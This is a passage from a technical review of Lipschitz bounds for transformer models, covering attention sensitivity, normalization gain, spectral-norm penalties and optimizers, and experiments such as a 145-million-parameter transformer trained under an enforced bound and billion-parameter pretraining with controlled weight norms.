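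These were small models from 2021, and only their attention blocks had a bound. The experiments measured loss and training stability, so they do not show whether the models' predictions changed less when someone altered the text.

Other designs keep a form of dot product but control its size. LipsFormer, a vision transformer, rescales queries and keys to a fixed length, and Newhouse and colleagues divide the scores by d instead of the usual √d. Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, object that replacements for standard attention add computation and take considerable effort to add to common inference software. They and several other groups have instead looked for bounds on the standard formula.

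### Bounds on a limited region

Like x², attention does have a Lipschitz bound if its inputs are limited to some region. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved a bound for inputs in which every token vector has length at most R. In the form that Yudin and colleagues give, it is

L ≤ √3 · ‖W_V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4N + 1) + N), where A = W_QW_Kᵀ/√d

For large R this grows as R²√N. The R² matches the variance in the proof above. The √N comes from the fact that many positions can attend to the same token. If all N positions copy one token and that token moves by a distance e, each of the N output rows moves by e, so the whole output moves by √N · e.

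The bound is very large at realistic sizes. A token with 4,096 entries and an RMS norm of 1 has length 64. For a head with 128-entry queries, 1,024 such tokens and spectral norms of 1 for all three weight matrices, the bound is about 40,000. Any two outputs of this head are at most 4,096 apart, because each consists of 1,024 averages of length at most 64 and so has a total length of at most 2,048. The bound therefore gives no extra information once the input changes by more than about 0.1, which is one part in 20,000 of its length. A sharper version by Yudin and colleagues lowers the bound to about 23,000.

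Castin and colleagues checked how the constant grows in two trained language models, BERT and GPT-2. On extracts of real text, the local Lipschitz constant of attention grew roughly as the fourth root of N, so a text 16 times as long doubled it. They also constructed inputs to the attention layers for which it grew as √N, which would quadruple it. The √N in the bound is therefore not an artefact of the proof, but ordinary text did not reach it. (For extremely long inputs a different bound takes over, which does not depend on N but grows faster than exponentially with R.)

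They also explain why large tokens need not make attention steep. They prove that, for a fixed number of tokens and a very large R, the local constant is at most a multiple of √N that does not depend on R, except for certain rare arrangements of tokens. The arrangement in the earlier proof, which has a token at exactly zero, must be one of these exceptions. Once that token moves away from zero, one token receives nearly all the weight and the variance drops sharply.

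Softmax's Lipschitz constant of 1/2 is also a worst case, so attention weights may often change less than it allows. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that this constant holds for every p-norm, including Euclidean length and the largest absolute entry, and that no smaller constant works. The worst case arises when two tokens share nearly all the weight equally. If one score then rises by a small amount h and the other falls by h, each of the two weights changes by about h/2.

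Trained models come very close to the limit of 1/2. Nair took attention scores from GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts from PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, and made small random changes to them. Across all the heads, layers and positions he tested, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3-8B. A typical ratio may be much lower, but a bound that covers every head cannot use a ratio below 1/2.

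A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its embeddings have a maximum norm and its inputs lie in a bounded region. If the text length is also limited, every transformer built from smooth operations has a finite Lipschitz constant on that region. Kim and colleagues stress that knowing such a constant exists gives no estimate of its size.

However, the embedding table limits R only at the first layer. An attention head with W_V of spectral norm 1 outputs averages of vectors no longer than R, and the residual connection adds them to the input, so the next layer may receive vectors of length 2R. After ten such blocks, the limit is 1,024R. The bound for attention grows with the square of this length, so it can be about a million times larger than in the first layer, even though every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1.

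### Normalization layers and their gain

Normalization layers stop this growth. Castin and colleagues point out that, whether these layers come directly before each attention block or after each residual addition, each input vector to attention has a maximum length that depends only on the normalization layer's parameters. For RMSNorm without learned scaling, which divides a vector by its RMS norm, that maximum is the square root of the number of entries.

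The price is that normalization can greatly magnify a change, as with the small vectors in the opening section. Layer norm can do this to large vectors too, because it subtracts the average entry before it rescales:

normalize(x) = (x − mean) / √(variance + ε)

where ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero. Take the vector (5.001, 4.999). Its mean is 5 and its variance is one millionth, so without ε the output is (1, −1). Swapping the two entries moves the input by 0.0028 and turns the output into (−1, 1), which is 2.83 away. The gain is 1,000. RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean, barely reacts to the same swap.

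With ε = 0.00001, the two outputs are about (0.30, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.30), and the gain is 302. The gain cannot exceed 1/√ε, which gives the limit of 316 stated earlier for this ε. A larger ε lowers the limit, to 10 for ε = 0.01 and to 1 for ε = 1. With ε = 1, the layer still keeps its output below an RMS norm of 1 and never magnifies anything, but it no longer brings small vectors up to a standard size. For example, a vector with an RMS norm of 0.1 comes out at about 0.1.

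Normalization makes a bound for attention possible, but its own gain multiplies that bound. In the example with 1,024 tokens, a normalization layer with a gain of up to 316 followed by a head with a bound of 40,000 gives a combined bound of about 13 million. A trained model may never come near this bound, since the normalization gain is only about 1 for a row whose entries have a standard deviation of 1. But a guarantee for all inputs has to allow for rows with almost no variance.

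### Penalties on weights and on attention patterns

Two groups have used local bounds to decide what to penalize during training. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, worked with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Their local bound for attention near an input X, for changes of length up to δ, is

N(N + 1) · (‖X‖ + δ)² · (‖W_V‖ ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ + ‖W_V‖)

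where ‖X‖ is the length of the whole grid and the other norms are spectral. Since the designer can control only the weights, SpecFormer adds the squared spectral norms of W_Q, W_K and W_V in every head to the training loss. With ordinary training, the reported share of attacked images that the network still classified correctly rose by 2.79 and 2.89 percentage points under two standard attacks.

This bound is too loose to explain much. If W_Q is zero, every position takes the average of all the values, and the true constant is the spectral norm of W_V, but the formula still multiplies that norm by N(N + 1) and by the squared length of the input.

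Yudin and colleagues derived a bound that includes the attention weights themselves:

‖W_V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖M(Pᵢ)‖)

Here ‖X‖ is a spectral norm too, and M(Pᵢ) is the Jacobian of softmax for row i. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in that row, the norm of M is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This bound is 0.5 if two tokens share the weight equally, 0.18 if they have 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.01 if a hundred tokens have equal weights. Attention is therefore least sensitive to changes in the scores when one token has nearly all the weight or many tokens share it evenly.

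The tokens 0, 10 and −10, with all weights equal to 1, make it easy to compare the bounds:

| Source of the value | Lipschitz constant or bound |
|---|---|
| Exact local constant | 67 |
| Yudin and colleagues | 134 |
| Castin and colleagues, for all tokens up to size 10 | 625 |
| SpecFormer, for very small changes | 4,800 |

Yudin and colleagues built a penalty called JaSMin on their bound. For each head, it adds the logarithm of p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) to the training loss, using either the largest value over the rows or the average. A variant with a parameter k encourages attention to spread evenly over at least k tokens.

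Spreading attention evenly across tokens does not guarantee stability. In the proof by Kim and colleagues, the attention weights are all equal. With N tokens, the norm of M is then 1/N, but ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to N and cancel it. JaSMin reduces the norm of M but does not limit the size of the tokens.

Yudin and colleagues compared the two penalties on ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, which they fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The attacks, PGD and AutoAttack, could change each colour value by up to 2 or 4 of the 255 brightness levels. PGD changes the image in a few small steps, while AutoAttack combines several attacks and is stronger. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

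| Penalty | No attack | PGD, 2 levels | PGD, 4 levels | AutoAttack, 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 26.9 | 12.9 | 2.1 |
| SpecFormer, strength 0.01 on all three matrices | 90.0 | 27.6 | 12.6 | 3.0 |
| JaSMin, k = 10, strength 0.01, averaged | 89.1 | 33.5 | 19.6 | 3.7 |

They also measured the spectral norm of the Jacobian for the whole network except the patch embedding. JaSMin lowered this norm considerably, while SpecFormer hardly changed its average. This is some evidence that shrinking the weight matrices does little to reduce the sensitivity of attention in practice, at least at the penalty strengths they tried.

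JaSMin's lead was smaller on CIFAR-10. With the settings in the table, it kept 27.4% of images correct under the four-level PGD attack, against 24.2% for SpecFormer. Under AutoAttack, SpecFormer was ahead, with 4.4% against 4.2%. Neither penalty produces a certificate, and under AutoAttack both left the network wrong on at least about 95% of images. The comparison covered only image classifiers, so it is unclear what flattening the attention pattern would do to a language model.

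### A product formula for whole language models

Some papers still apply the multiplication rule to language models as if attention were an ordinary layer. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on "impossible languages", versions of English with the words reversed, shuffled or marked according to unnatural rules. They also introduced an optimizer that caps singular values, and justified it with a lemma stating that a language model's global Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the spectral norms of its linear layers and the Lipschitz constants of its activation functions.

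The proof treats the model as a single chain of alternating linear layers and activation functions, and it counts softmax as an activation function with a constant of at most 1. But in attention, the input to softmax is a product of two quantities that both depend on X, and the output of softmax multiplies a third. The chain includes neither multiplication. The three-token example is a counterexample, because its weights all equal 1 and the lemma therefore gives a bound of at most 1, but with the tokens 0, 10 and −10 the rate is 67.

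Elsewhere in their analysis, Jia and colleagues assume that the inputs come from a limited region and that the models are Lipschitz there. This ensures that a Lipschitz constant exists, but it does not make the product formula correct. The formula fails in the counterexample even though the tokens there are no larger than 10.

They also treat residual connections incorrectly, arguing that these connections add changes instead of multiplying them and so do not raise the constant above the product. But a residual connection turns a block's bound of L into 1 + L (see the opening section). If each of 24 blocks multiplies its input by 0.1 and adds the result to that input, the stack enlarges every change about tenfold, whereas the lemma gives a bound of 10⁻²⁴. The lemma also omits the factor that a correct formula needs for every normalization layer, although all the models in the experiments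 contain such layers.

The experimental results do not depend on the lemma. On Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the new optimizer lowered perplexity, the exponential of the validation loss, from 7.37 to 6.97 on one shuffled language and from 5.47 to 5.11 on a partly reversed one. But the optimizer also penalizes large weights and keeps the weights near their starting values, so the singular-value cap may not be responsible. Jia and colleagues report no matching figure for the new optimizer on ordinary English, so it is unclear whether the improvement is specific to disturbed text or comes from better fine-tuning in general.

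## A 145-million-parameter transformer trained under an enforced bound

The product formula is correct only if every operation in the model has a bound. In July 2025, Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers that meet this condition, and they knew of no earlier transformer that had kept such a bound beyond the start of training. They removed or replaced the operations that have no useful bound, capped the norms of the weight matrices at every step, and used those norms to calculate a bound for the whole model. Their largest models have 145 million parameters, slightly more than the smallest GPT-2. One of these has a bound of 10 but predicts text poorly, while another predicts as well as an ordinary model of its size but has a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

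### Replacing the operations that have no bound

Newhouse and colleagues started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time. The contest model normalizes the input to each block, normalizes queries and keys again, and limits the size of the logits. Newhouse and colleagues removed all three steps. They also replaced the activation function, which squares positive inputs and so has no global bound on its slope, with GELU divided by its maximum slope of 1.1289. The scaled GELU has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

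The residual connections became weighted averages. Instead of x + block(x), each one computes

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x)

where N is the number of residual connections, here 24. If every block has a bound of 1, so does every average, and depth no longer matters. If every block has a bound of 2, each average has a bound of 25/24, and 24 in a row have a bound of about 2.7. Ordinary residual connections around the same blocks would have a bound of 3²⁴, or about 280 billion. The averaging also weakens the direct path through the model, which carries only (23/24)²⁴, or 36%, of the original embedding to the end.

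In attention, they divide the dot products by d, the number of entries in a query, and not by √d. The original transformer used √d because the dot product of two random vectors with entries of typical size 1 is usually around √d. But if the query and key point in the same direction, their dot product is d. Dividing by d therefore keeps every score between −1 and 1, provided that queries and keys have RMS norms of at most 1. For larger vectors, Newhouse and colleagues extend an earlier theorem by Large and colleagues. If q, k and v are the largest RMS norms of any query, key and value, attention has a Lipschitz bound of

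max(1, v · max(q, k))

with respect to the sum of the changes in queries, keys and values. For vectors with an RMS norm of 1 the bound is 1, and for vectors ten times as large it is 100. Because each token supplies a query, a key and a value, a change to it can count three times, so the model also divides the output of attention by 3.

This bound does not grow with the length of the text, unlike the bounds in the previous section. It measures a change by its largest RMS norm at any one position, so a change to one token counts only once even if every other position copies that token.

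The formula still needs a limit on the size of the vectors, which here comes from the weights rather than the usual normalization layers. After every training step, the program rescales the embeddings to an RMS norm of 1 and caps the RMS-to-RMS norm of every other matrix at a chosen maximum, σ_max.

### LipsFormer and its unconstrained weights

Part of this design follows *LipsFormer*, in which Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) built image classifiers from transformer blocks with known bounds. Their substitute for layer norm subtracts the average entry without dividing by the standard deviation, so it cannot greatly magnify a small vector. They also multiply each block's output by a learned factor that starts at 0.1 or 0.2, and rescale every query, key and value to a length of about 1.

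LipsFormer sets the spectral norms of its weights only at the start of training. Qi and colleagues wanted to stabilize the early steps, when transformers most often fail, and their models trained without the usual warm-up period of low learning rates. One reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet. They mention that restricting certain scaling parameters could keep the bound throughout training, but they did not restrict them.

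Rescaling the queries and keys also brings back the problem of small vectors. The LipsFormer bound for attention contains a factor of 1/√ε, where ε is the constant that prevents division by zero. Newhouse and colleagues found that the official code sets ε to zero, which may leave the model with no finite bound. In their own version for text, they set ε to 10⁻⁶, which makes the factor 1,000. They calculated a bound of about 10¹³⁰ for this version after training.

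Even that number is probably too low. The largest term in the formula grows with the square of the number of tokens, but Newhouse and colleagues used 128, the dimension of an attention head, in place of the token count. For a text of 1,024 tokens, each attention block's bound would be about 64 times as large, which adds more than 20 orders of magnitude over 12 layers.

### Why Muon makes a firm limit possible

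To keep a matrix's spectral norm under a cap, it helps to know how much a single update can raise it. AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, controls the size of each entry in an update but not the update's spectral norm, which can vary widely as a result. If every entry of a 1,000-by-1,000 update is 0.001, its spectral norm is 1. If the entries are the same size but have random signs, the norm is only about 0.06. Muon sets all the singular values of an update to about 1 and multiplies the result by the learning rate η, so the update's norm is never much more than η.

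Weight decay then gives a limit on the weights. At each step, decay of strength λ shrinks the matrix by a factor of 1 − ηλ, and the update adds at most η to its norm:

‖new W‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ) · ‖W‖ + η

The two effects balance when the norm is 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.02, for example, a norm of 10 loses 0.02 (0.2%) to decay and gains at most 0.02 from the update. A norm of 12 loses 0.024 and gains at most 0.02, so it shrinks. A norm that starts below 10 can never exceed 10. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) shows that the same kind of limit applies to any optimizer with bounded updates, whichever norm one uses to measure them.

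Muon's updates are only approximately orthogonal, so Yan and colleagues raise the limit to (1 + ε)/λ, where ε is the largest amount by which an update's norm exceeds 1 before multiplication by η. Newhouse and colleagues chose a version of Muon for which this norm is at most 1.145, and added 5% for rounding errors.

Weights can grow large even when each update is small, because many updates in the same direction add up. *Musec* (2026) measured spectral norms of 300 to 400 in a NanoGPT model trained with plain Muon at a learning rate of 0.2. Two optimizers that clip singular values kept the norms below 10.

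### Four ways to enforce the cap

Weight decay shrinks every singular value, even those far below the limit, and enforcing a limit of 1 would require a very strong decay of λ = 1. Newhouse and colleagues therefore compared weight decay with six other methods, four of which they either pursued furthest or designed for this purpose.

When a matrix's norm exceeds σ_max, spectral normalization here divides the matrix by the ratio of its norm to σ_max. The program underestimates the norm because it runs only two rounds of power iteration, so in practice the norms end up about 10% too high.

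The spectral hammer finds the direction that the matrix stretches most and resets only that singular value to σ_max. This suits AdamW, whose updates tend to enlarge a few directions at a time. Because Muon enlarges many directions at once, other singular values can exceed σ_max while the hammer resets the largest, so the hammer does not guarantee a bound.

The spectral hard cap lowers every singular value above σ_max and leaves the rest unchanged. Computing all the singular values, clipping them and rebuilding the matrix is slow on GPUs, so the hard cap uses a fixed polynomial with only odd powers, which changes all the singular values through matrix multiplication. For example, WWᵀW has the same principal directions as W, but its singular values are the cubes of W's. The polynomial approximates the cap and always has some error. Late in training, when the learning rate is close to zero,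 these errors can be larger than the updates and build up.

The spectral soft cap applies two polynomials, first x − αx³ and then x + αx³. Together they barely change small singular values but lower large ones. The program calculates the strength α from the learning rate, so that a singular value at the cap returns to it after the largest possible update. With σ_max = 1, η = 0.1 and no weight decay, α is about 0.159. A singular value of 1.1 then becomes 1, while 0.5 becomes 0.498 and 0.1 stays practically the same.

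Newhouse and colleagues prove that, with exact arithmetic, the soft cap keeps the norm at or below σ_max throughout training. The proof relies on Muon because it requires a known limit on the size of each update. It also assumes that every update is aligned with the matrix's top direction. Real updates often aren't, so the soft cap can shrink the weights more than necessary, especially near the end of training.

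Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, describes three ways a matrix at its cap can still learn: its smaller singular values can grow, its top direction can rotate, and a different direction can become the top one. Li's theory assumes that rescaling the weights does not change the loss, which is a reasonable approximation for networks with normalization layers but not for the models here.

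The methods performed differently on a small image classifier, a three-layer MLP (a plain chain of matrices and nonlinear functions) trained on CIFAR-10. With Muon, spectral normalization and the two caps came within one percentage point of ordinary weight decay's accuracy and had smaller bounds. The other methods came within four points. Over 2,400 training runs on images and Shakespeare's plays, Muon consistently achieved both lower loss and smaller bounds than AdamW.

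### Calculating a bound for the whole model

The calculation goes through the model twice. The first pass finds an upper limit on the RMS norm of the activations at each layer, starting from 1 for the embeddings. Attention takes weighted averages, which cannot be larger than the largest value averaged, so only the value and output matrices can increase the norm. A feed-forward block multiplies the norm by at most the product of its two matrices' norms, divided by 1.1289. The residual connection averages each block's output with its input, so the program averages their limits in the same way.

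The second pass tracks the Lipschitz bound. If the bound is L before a residual connection, it is at most

((N − 1)/N) · L + (1/N) · L · L_block

afterwards. For a feed-forward block, L_block depends only on its two matrices. For attention, it also depends on the sizes of the queries, keys and values, which is why the first pass is necessary.

The published formula mistakenly divides the feed-forward block's Lipschitz bound by 1.1289, even though the rescaled GELU already has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Correcting this would raise the bound of 10 by about 6% and at most quadruple the much larger bounds.

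### Images and Shakespeare

To test robustness, Newhouse and colleagues attacked two MLPs that each classified about 45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8, and the one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2. These bounds use RMS norms. In the Euclidean norm, which the certificates for image classifiers use, they are about 435 and 0.87, because the networks have 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs.

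On 2,000 test images, the capped network's accuracy fell more slowly than the ordinary network's as the attacks got stronger. The capped network gave the correct class a lower average probability on unaltered images, but that probability also fell more slowly, while the ordinary network's dropped sharply. The two networks used different optimizers, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the cap. An accuracy of 45% is also very low for CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt's smallest network reaches 81.5%.

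The next test used a transformer with about 2 million parameters to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. With a bound below 2, it reached a validation loss of 1.29 and predicted about 60% of characters correctly. The baseline from Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a widely used program for training small language models, had a loss of 1.47.

The experiment shows that a small transformer can predict characters well with a low bound, but not that the bound improves predictions. The baseline was wider and twice as deep, and it trained for 5,000 steps with AdamW, while the capped model trained for 2,000 with Muon. Newhouse and colleagues say that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully. They also had to give each residual layer half the learning rate of the next one, and they do not know why this was necessary. The best loss in their search was 1.20, from a model with a bound of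 about 6.

### The cost on internet text

The 145-million-parameter models predict tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The table gives the main results. The last column shows the largest single activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | σ_max | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 27 | 148,480 |
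| LipsFormer, adapted to text | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 4.130 | 62 | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 156 | 14 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 35 | 292 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 3.810 | 45 | 71 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.582 | 36 | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 27 | 160 |

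A perplexity of 156 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 156 equally likely tokens. The baseline's perplexity is 27. The 10-Lipschitz model gives the true next token a typical probability of 0.6%, compared with 3.8% for the baseline. The difference compounds, so the baseline gives the true wording of a 20-token sentence a probability about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as high. This is a large loss of fluency for a model of this size.

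The low cap may prevent attention from concentrating on the right token. If queries and keys have RMS norms of at most 1 and the scores aren't scaled up afterwards, every score lies between −1 and 1. A token that scores 1 while 999 others score −1 then gets only 0.7% of the attention weight. With σ_max = 16, queries and keys can be much larger, so attention can pick out a single token. But Newhouse and colleagues adjusted the attention scale as well as the weights, so this may not be the whole explanation.

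The model that matched the baseline needed four times as many training tokens as the speedrun, but fewer than a third of the 8.9 billion that Karpathy's original model used to reach the same loss. The 10-Lipschitz model trained on only 0.7 billion tokens, so longer training might reduce its loss somewhat. The table has no models with bounds between 10 and 10¹⁰⁵, so it doesn't show how much a bound of 1,000, for example, would reduce accuracy.

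LipsFormer did worse than the soft-capped model despite having a higher bound. It was at a disadvantage because it was designed for image classifiers and because the adapted version followed the official code in skipping each residual block half the time during training. Newhouse and colleagues did help it by training it with Muon, since its accuracy with AdamW was only 22.7%.

The clearest benefit of the caps was stable training. The model with the new attention and residual connections but no normalization diverged unless it was trained with caps. The capped model's largest activations were hundreds of times smaller than the baseline's. Smaller activations should be easier to store in low-precision number formats, but Newhouse and colleagues left that for future work.

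### Replacing one token in the 10-Lipschitz model

A bound of 10 guarantees almost nothing when someone replaces a token. Every embedding has an RMS norm of 1, so the logits can change by up to 20, as in the opening section's example, or up to 14 if the old and new embeddings are perpendicular.

These limits are RMS norms over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If the whole change is in a single logit, that logit can move by 20 × √50,000, or about 4,500 (about 3,200 for perpendicular embeddings). Raising one logit by 10 multiplies that token's odds by about 22,000, so limits in the thousands are too loose to rule out any change in prediction.

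A tighter limit than 20 can be derived without the Lipschitz bound. Newhouse and colleagues state that no activation vector in this model has an RMS norm above 1. The last matrix has a cap of 1 and the model then multiplies the logits by 8, so their RMS norm is at most about 8. The logits for any two texts can therefore differ by no more than about 16. The Lipschitz bound gives a higher limit because its distance measure can give the same value to replacing one token as to replacing the whole text.

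The bound is more useful for very small shifts in the embeddings. As with image certificates, greedy decoding must pick the same token if the gap between the top two logits is more than the shift multiplied by √2 × 10 × √50,000, or about 3,160. A gap of 10 would certify the choice against shifts of up to 0.003, which is 0.3% of an embedding's size. Since the logits have an RMS norm of at most about 8, the largest possible gap is about 1,800, which would certify only shifts of up to 0.57, less than half the distance between two perpendicular embeddings.

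The probabilities are similarly limited. With Nair's constant of 1/2 for softmax, a shift of s changes them by a Euclidean distance of at most 1,118s. Two probability distributions are never more than √2 apart, so this limit is informative only for shifts below about 0.0013. At a shift of 0.0001, the guarantee is meaningful because no logit can move by more than 0.22. Rounding errors in the embedding table can cause a shift that small, but replacing a word always causes a larger one.

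The Shakespeare model has a smaller bound and only 65 characters to choose from, but replacing one character of its input could still change a logit by up to 32. All these figures are worst cases, and the actual changes may be far smaller.

### How the bound reaches 10²⁶⁴

With σ_max = 16, the bound grows much faster than the number of layers. In a rough calculation where every matrix has an RMS-to-RMS norm of exactly 16 and attention uses the standard 1/d scale, each feed-forward block multiplies the Lipschitz bound by about 10. The factor for an attention block depends on the square of the activation limit from the first pass, and that limit grows about 47-fold with each layer.

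| Layer | Limit on activations entering the layer | Factor from its attention block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,700 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 million |
| 3 | 2,200 | 13 billion |
| 12 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 10⁴⁰ |

Multiplying the factors for the 12 layers gives about 10²⁷⁴. This is close enough to explain the published 10²⁶⁴, since the actual norms and attention scale may not match these assumptions exactly. If the activation limit stayed at 1, the same weights would give a bound of about 10⁵³. Most of the exponent therefore comes from allowing for activations to grow in every layer, which makes attention steeper. Because this growth compounds, doubling the depth would nearly triple the exponent, even though the residual connections would give each block half as much weight.

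The exponent is also very sensitive to the cap. If every norm were 10% higher, which is how far spectral normalization overshoots in practice, the calculated bound would be more than 20 orders of magnitude larger. A valid guarantee must therefore use accurate upper limits on the final norms rather than the target.

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ has no practical use as a guarantee. It would limit the change in the logits to an RMS of 1 only if the embeddings moved by less than 10⁻²⁶⁴, but the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

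The true Lipschitz constant may be far lower. The largest activation in the 393,000-token batch was 160, while the first pass allows RMS norms above 10¹⁸. If every activation vector provably had an RMS norm of at most 160, the rough calculation would give a bound of about 10¹⁰⁶ instead of 10²⁷⁴. That bound would still be useless, but the reduction suggests that much of the published bound comes from activation sizes that do not occur in ordinary text.

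But it does not prove that the model is steady, because small outputs can still change quickly. For example, sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1, but near zero it turns a change of 0.001 into one of 0.84. The batch was also ordinary text, and a bound for all inputs has to cover text designed to produce large activations.

### Missing tests and later work

Newhouse and colleagues ran adversarial attacks only on the image classifiers. For the language models, they report loss, accuracy and activation sizes, but not how much the outputs change when the text is edited or the embeddings are perturbed. Measuring this would show whether the capped models are steadier than the baseline in practice, though it could not prove an upper limit on sensitivity.

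Their data release, *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks*, contains the weights of the two image classifiers and the best Shakespeare model, but not those of the larger models trained on internet text. Anyone who wants to test the larger models has to retrain them, which takes only 5 to 10 minutes on eight H100 data-centre GPUs.

Later work has mostly addressed other parts of the problem. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites the method as a way to enforce norms during training, and notes that much of the work on certified robustness for transformers is on vision. *Musec* and Li study how clipping affects training. Jia and colleagues report that their optimizer, which also clips singular values, got as far in 200 fine-tuning steps as the original optimizer did in 500, but they did not calculate a bound for the whole model. Developers have also capped the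 weights of models with billions of parameters, mainly to keep training stable. None of the four papers repeats the internet-text experiment with an enforced bound.

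## Pretraining at billions of parameters with controlled weight norms

Newhouse and colleagues capped the weight norms of their 145-million-parameter transformer, but they also removed its normalization layers, weakened its residual connections and changed how it scales attention scores. Any of these changes could explain its poor predictions at a low Lipschitz bound. Developers of larger models have controlled weight-matrix norms while leaving most of the architecture alone, so their results are better evidence of how norm control itself affects performance. They wanted stable training rather than robustness. In an unstable run, activations or attention scores grow until the loss jumps, and the run may not recover.

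In 2023, Zhai and colleagues at Apple proposed an early method of this kind, σReparam, to stop attention from collapsing onto a few tokens, which often accompanied unstable training. σReparam divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiplies it by a learned number, so training can raise the norm only through that number. More recent methods build the control into the optimizer.

### A fixed norm for every matrix

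Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, introduced the Spectral Sphere Optimizer. It holds the spectral norm of every weight matrix inside the transformer's blocks at

R = c · √(d_out/d_in)

where d_in and d_out are the numbers of input and output entries and c is a constant, the radius. Every matrix then has an RMS-to-RMS norm of c.

The square root comes from the spectral condition of Yang and colleagues, which also applies this scaling to each update. Under this condition, activations and their changes should have the same typical size at any width, and a learning rate tuned on a small model should also suit a large one. The condition does not fix the value of c.

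Muon satisfies only half of this condition, because it controls the updates but not the weights. Weight decay limits the weights' RMS-to-RMS norm (see the previous section), but only to about 10 with the decay of 0.1 that Xie and colleagues used for their Muon baseline.

The new optimizer looks for the update that lowers the loss fastest without changing the norm. Suppose a matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and its target norm is 2. The matrix stretches the first coordinate most, so only the top-left entry of a small update has much effect on the norm. If the gradient has rows (3, 2) and (2, 1), Muon sets both of its singular values to 1, which gives an update with rows (0.45, 0.89) and (0.89, −0.45). Subtracting a tenth of this update lowers the matrix's norm from 2 to 1.96.

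The Spectral Sphere Optimizer adds a number λ to the gradient's top-left entry, then sets the result's singular values to 1. With λ = −2, the update has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and because its top-left entry is zero, it is tangent to the set of matrices with norm 2. For a larger matrix, the optimizer adds λ times u₁v₁ᵀ, where v₁ is the direction that the matrix stretches most and u₁ is the direction it sends v₁ to. It finds λ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains the right value.

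Subtracting a tenth of the tangent update leaves a norm of 2.01 instead of 2. Halving the step would reduce the error about fourfold, but even small errors would add up over thousands of steps. The program therefore multiplies the matrix by the target norm divided by the current norm. It does this at the start of the next step so that one round of power iteration can serve both the rescaling and the next tangent update.

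This rescaling also raises a norm that has fallen too low, unlike the method of Jia and colleagues, which lowers only the singular values above a threshold. After rescaling, the smaller singular values can be anything up to R. Because the rescaling already limits weight size, Xie and colleagues drop weight decay for these matrices. They also tested a simpler variant, MuonSphere, which uses Muon's ordinary update and rescales the weights without searching for λ.

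*Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a stricter update that needs no rescaling. The update leaves the most-stretched direction unchanged, so in the example it could change only the bottom-right entry. The norm stays at 2 unless a step is large enough to push the second singular value above the first. In very wide random matrices, the two largest singular values are almost equal, so even a small step can do this, and Zhao adds the rescaling back for that case.

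### Loss, test scores and computing time

Xie and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, using the architecture of Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model from Alibaba. AdamW ended with a validation loss of 2.588 after 23,000 steps. Muon reached that loss in 12% fewer steps and the Spectral Sphere Optimizer in 19% fewer. All three optimizers used the learning rate that was best for AdamW, which was half the rate that suited the other two, so the comparison, if anything, favours AdamW.

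The table also gives results on standard tests. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage. The average covers eight tests of language, common sense and school science, including LAMBADA. The times are for one training step of about 4 million tokens.

| Optimizer | Steps to reach a loss of 2.588 | Seconds per step | LAMBADA perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 23,000 | 6.73 | 5.40 | 54.75% |
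| Muon | 12% fewer | 6.88 | 5.05 | 55.26% |
| MuonSphere | not stated | 6.95 | 4.87 | 56.19% |
| Spectral Sphere | 19% fewer | 7.67 | 5.00 | 56.35% |

These results show no sign that a fixed norm harms capability. MuonSphere, which differs from Muon mainly in the rescaling, scored almost a point higher. The differences are small, though, and Xie and colleagues do not report how much scores vary across repeated runs. One of the eight tests, CommonsenseQA, adds little information because all four models scored between 19% and 21% on its five-option questions, about as well as guessing.

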